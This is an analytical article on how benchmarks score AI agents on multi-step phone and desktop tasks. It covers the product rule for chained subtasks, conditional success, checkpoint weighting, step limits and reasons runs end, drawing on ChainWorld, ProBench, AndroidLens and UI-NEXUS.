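The agent in the first row needs better control of the apps and the one in the last row needs better reasoning, but their final scores are the same. Conditional success helps locate the problem. If the reasoning comes between the second and third subtasks, the middle row's agent would have a conditional success of 56% on the third subtask and 80% on the others.

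The checker can separate the two causes within that 56% only if it also records the answer the agent reached. In the expense example, a correct total in an unsent draft would point to an error in operating the messaging app rather than in the reasoning.

### ChainWorld and the product rule

ChainWorld is a convenient place to try the product rule because most of its chains seem to be independent sequences. Weighted by how many chains of two, three and four tasks Siu and colleagues built, the predicted completion rate for an agent with subtask success q is

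(119q² + 94q³ + 134q⁴) / 347

For GPT-5.5 in the one-prompt mode, q = 0.49 gives a completion rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 15%. The table gives the same calculation for the other models and for chains handed over turn by turn.

| Model | One prompt: predicted | One prompt: actual | Turn by turn: predicted | Turn by turn: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 15% | 26% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
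| Kimi 2.5 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The rule's overall prediction for GPT-5.5 in one prompt is close partly by luck, because its errors for the longer chains roughly cancel out. The rule predicts 24%, 12% and 6% for chains of two, three and four tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed 24%, 4% and 13%.

Most of the actual rates are higher than predicted, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate in one prompt is more than twice the predicted rate. One likely reason is that the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's four-task chains use an app in which the agent completes each task 90% of the time, and the other half use an app in which it completes each task 50% of the time. Its average subtask success rate is 70%, so the rule predicts that it will complete 24% of the chains. But it completes 66% of the easy chains and 6% of the hard ones, an average of 36%.

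Varied difficulty has this effect only when easy tasks tend to be in the same chains. If every chain had two tasks from each app, the agent would complete 20% of chains, slightly less than the rule predicts. ChainWorld probably groups tasks of similar difficulty, because its compatibility rules favour tasks from the same app.

Failures can also cluster within a run. Suppose an agent attempts 100 chains of four tasks and fails 80 of the 400 tasks. If it fails one task in each of 80 chains, it completes only 20 chains. If it abandons 20 chains at the start and finishes all the others, it completes 80. Subtask success is 80% in both cases. An agent that sometimes gives up on a whole chain can therefore score higher than the product rule predicts, although giving up may be the kind of problem that a test of composition should reveal.

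### What a low completion rate can prove

Errors on individual tasks can lead to low completion rates on chains even if joining the tasks adds no difficulty, so ChainWorld's best result, 31%, is not proof that agents struggle to combine tasks. Under the product rule, an agent that did 80% of the tasks correctly on their own, and did no worse when they were joined, would complete about 52% of the chains. At 63%, it would complete 26%.

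An agent whose completion rate matches the rule may still have a composition gap. The predictions in the table use subtask success rates measured inside the chains, which already include any harm from chaining. If joining tasks lowered an agent's success on each one from 80% to 50%, the rule would correctly predict its completion rate from the 50%, and the drop wouldn't show in the comparison.

To measure the gap, researchers need to measure p on the same tasks given separately. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score of 78.7% on single desktop tasks would imply a completion rate of 49%. The actual rates were 15% and 31%, but this is only a rough indication of a gap because the two sets of tasks differ.

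### The same problem in research on long tasks

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggests that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute that the work would take a person. This is the product rule applied to many tiny subtasks. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

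Later analyses found that success rates fall more slowly than this on long tasks, as if agents became less likely to fail the further they got. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such data can't show whether the chance of failure changes during a task or just differs between tasks.

In the two-app example, the agent completes 70% of the first tasks over all the chains. Among the runs that are still faultless, it completes 76% of the second tasks, 81% of the third and 84% of the fourth. Its ability never changes. The rates rise because the hard chains fail early, so most of the runs that get far are easy ones. Conditional success rates can therefore be misread as showing that an agent improves as it goes along, and researchers should compare them on the same task rather than across a whole benchmark.

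### Where longer tasks break

Wang and colleagues, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, gradually lengthened tasks in two ways to see where agents begin to fail. Breadth extension joins independent tasks, while depth extension inserts steps the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

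As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or fell gently at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. A constant error rate would produce a different pattern. Under the product rule, the first added subtask lowers success by the most percentage points, and each further one lowers it by less. The later, sharp drop suggests that something fails at a certain length, such as the agent's plan or its memory, although a fixed step limit could have the same effect.

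In the robot tests, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, and on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. If each subtask had a 93% chance of success, the overall rate would fall to 41% only after about 12 subtasks, but Wang and colleagues describe a steep decline after only minimal lengthening. However, the agent wrote its whole plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't correct mistakes as a GUI agent can. The rates also appear to come from only nine tasks at each length, run three times.

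For the web and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run, so that later failures would come from the added length. This selection overstates the baseline success rate. If an agent completes each task in a pool 70% of the time, 70% of the tasks will pass a single trial and appear to have a success rate of 100%. Pairs of those tasks would succeed 49% of the time, so the apparent fall from 100% to 49% would involve no composition gap. Repeated trials, such as those He and colleagues ran on phone tasks, reduce this problem.

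Some of the failed web runs do show trouble specific to composed tasks. One agent had to find out what customers thought of a brush and then look up the cost of two orders. It tried a web address that led to an error page and kept retrying it instead of turning to the orders, which didn't depend on the brush. In another run, the agent added a detergent to a wish list and read the total of a cancelled order, as instructed. It then decided that it still had to add a detergent and began searching again.

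In the second run, subtask success would count two completed parts, and only the sequence of actions shows that the agent lost track. Wang and colleagues classify such failures by whether the information has dropped out of the agent's context or is still there but ignored. A longer memory would help only with the first problem. Two experts who labelled 40 failed runs didn't always agree on the labels. Their kappa was 0.61, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

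### When the final screen hides the link

As with the court booking, a test that checks only the final state may pass an agent that skipped the decision. *ProBench* gives the example "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse", where the last screen shows a mouse ready to buy whether or not the agent compared prices.

The effect is easy to add to the earlier formula. Let r be the chance that the agent does the reasoning correctly, and g the chance that a wrong or missing answer passes anyway. Measured success is then

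pⁿ × (r + (1 − r)g)

For the chain with p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, measured success is 29% if no wrong answer can pass. It rises to 35% if the agent has an even chance of guessing right, and to 41% if the check accepts any mouse, which is the same score as for a chain with no reasoning.

*ProBench* therefore divides tasks into those a judge can assess from the last screen and those in which certain earlier steps also matter. For the second group, an AI judge receives the final screenshot and a written list of what the agent clicked. Software takes the description of each click from the accessibility tree, or a model writes it after comparing the screens before and after the click.

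The judge made more errors on tasks that required intermediate evidence. It agreed with human verdicts 96.0% of the time on tasks that needed only the last screen. On the others, it agreed 89.7% of the time when it used descriptions from the accessibility tree and 94.1% when it used descriptions written by a model. The main experiments used the accessibility tree.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best agent tested, completed 45.6% of the final-screen tasks and 27.9% of those with required steps. The published rates imply 149 and 68 tasks, respectively. The difference is probably not due to chance alone, but it doesn't measure how much having to remember or reason lowers completion, since the two groups contain different tasks and the judge made more errors on the second group.

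Requiring particular steps can also be unfair. *ProBench* treats sorting by price as crucial to finding the cheapest mouse, but an agent could scroll through all the results and compare them. In an app with controlled contents, the checker could test whether the agent chose the cheapest mouse. Evidence from intermediate steps is most useful in commercial apps, where the checker often has no reference answer.

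### How partial credit treats order

AndroidLens, the phone benchmark by Cao and colleagues, gives credit for ordered and unordered milestones within its tasks, which take a person 26 steps on average. The judge checks for an ordered milestone only after the previous one has been met, so an agent that misses the second of five ordered milestones gets 20%, even if it completes the last three.

This scoring is sensible when the later milestones need the missing one. Otherwise, it treats independent milestones as a chain. An agent that completes each of four unrelated milestones with probability 0.8 would score 59% instead of 80%. With ten milestones it would score 36%, although none of them is harder than before. Cao and colleagues found that progress fell as tasks grew longer and attribute this to lost context and accumulated errors, but the scoring rule may also have added to the decline.

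Partial credit was introduced because whole-task success was too low to separate the agents. The best agent, Mobile-Agent-E, completed 12.7% of the 110 tasks and had average progress of 50.5%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed two tasks (1.8%), but its average progress was 40.4%.

AgentCPM-GUI-8B's progress is surprisingly high. If every milestone in a strict chain is equally hard and whole-task success is W, average progress can't exceed

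(1 − W) / ln(1/W)

however many milestones there are. For W = 1.8%, the limit is about 25%. The agent could exceed it only if the early milestones were easier than the later ones, if it got credit for unordered milestones, or if the judge was too generous. All three are plausible. Cao and colleagues themselves observed that agents typically completed only the first milestones of a task, so 40% progress shouldn't be read as 40% of the difficult work.

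### Weights and double counting

A partial score can depend as much on the choice of checkpoints as on the agent's behaviour. For the instruction to set an alarm for the meeting time in Anna's message, a designer might give equal credit for opening the message, opening the Clock app, starting a new alarm, choosing the right time and saving the alarm. An agent that completes the other steps but makes up the time gets 80%. If the designer checks only that an alarm exists and that its time is right, the same agent gets 50%. If the time is the only checkpoint, it gets 0%.

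Checkpoints can also count one mistake several times. Suppose the agent misreads one digit of a phone number, then saves the number as a contact, sends a message to that contact and copies the number into a note. All three checkpoints fail. Three failures may be a fair measure of the harm to the user, but they overstate how often the agent makes mistakes.

*OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state with all of a task's checkpoints in no fixed order. This avoids penalising an agent for taking an unusual route, but a single early error can still affect many checkpoints. Researchers who want to measure the agent's skill could group the checkpoints that depend on the same result and count each group once. Those who want to measure harm to the user would do better to give the most weight to the results the user asked for and none to opening an app.

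### Step limits change the comparison

The UI-NEXUS tests by Guo and colleagues limit the agent to about twice as many steps as the shortest solution needs. This limit grows with the task, but its effect still changes with task length, because the agent can use steps it saves on one subtask for another.

For example, suppose each subtask can be done in 5 steps. The agent takes 7 steps 80% of the time and 15 steps the rest of the time, but always gets there in the end. With a limit of twice the shortest solution, its results are as follows:

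| Subtasks | Step limit | Success rate | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 30 | 90% | 51% |

The longer task is easier only because of the step limit. An agent that is slow on one of three subtasks still finishes the task within its limit, in 29 steps, but an agent that is slow on one of two needs 22 steps, just over that task's limit.

AndroidLens stops every run after 50 steps. Cao and colleagues compared how many steps agents and people took to reach milestones, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 1.81 times as many as people. At that rate, it would run out of steps on any task that takes a person more than about 27 steps, which is not much longer than the average task. Mobile-Agent-E took 1.18 times as many steps as people, so it could finish tasks that take a person up to about 42. Part of the difference in the two agents' success on long tasks may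 therefore reflect how many steps they use.

The same step limit can allow some agents more actions than others. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) reports that in the published results for *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 carried out actions in batches, whereas the Claude, MiniMax, Kimi and Qwen models took one at a time. A limit of 500 steps therefore allowed GPT-5.5 many more clicks.

### Reasons for stopping

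How a run ends can help explain a low score. Guo and colleagues divide endings into success, stopping too early, running out of steps, deciding the task is impossible, and producing output that the software can't read. The same agent's mix of endings can differ greatly between apps. On English online apps, M3A never stopped too early but ran out of steps in 68% of runs, whereas on the controllable apps it stopped too early more often than it ran out of steps.

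Guo and colleagues used the same heading for runs in which Mobile-Agent-E judged the task impossible and runs that its program ended because the agent kept repeating an action or making the same kind of error. The 30% of tasks on controllable apps under that heading therefore includes some that the program ended.

*ProBench* counts loops separately, ending a run when the agent repeats the same action five times in a row. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, about 45% were loops, another 45% reached the 15-step limit, and in 10% the agent wrongly declared that it had finished. Raising the step limit could help only with the second group. Another model, UI-R1-E-3B, scored zero because it never signalled completion, even after doing a task correctly, so its score doesn't measure how well it could combine subtasks.

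Whether an early stop is a failure depends on the structure of the task. In an independent sequence, an agent that stops early has usually left out a subtask. In a chain, an agent that is missing an earlier result may be right to stop and report the problem, since it would otherwise have to invent the result. In a conditional task, stopping without a booking can be the correct outcome, for example when it rains and the indoor court is full. A benchmark that counts every early stop as the same kind of failure would penalise the more careful agent in the last two cases.

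### What to report for each structure

Whole-task success matters for every structure because it measures how often the user gets everything they asked for. The table lists other results that would help readers interpret it.

| Structure | What to report with whole-task success | What this helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sequence | Success on each part given alone, subtask success within the sequence, and the completion rate that the product rule predicts from the separate parts | Difficulty of the parts and the cost of combining them |
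| Context transition | Conditional success on each subtask, whether the agent passed on the right value, and success when it is given that value | Losing a result and failing to operate the next app |
| Deep dive | The same results as for a context transition, plus whether the agent found all the necessary information and reached the right answer | Collecting information, reasoning and operating the apps |
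| Parallel parts that feed a later step | Success on each part, and success on the later step when all the parts were correct | Failing a part and failing to bring the results together |
| Conditional instruction | The share of instructions on which the agent passes every version, and how often it carries out the wrong branch | Following the condition and guessing |
| All structures | The step limit, what counts as a step, the reasons for stopping, the number of runs and the checker's error rate | The agent's ability and the effects of the test |
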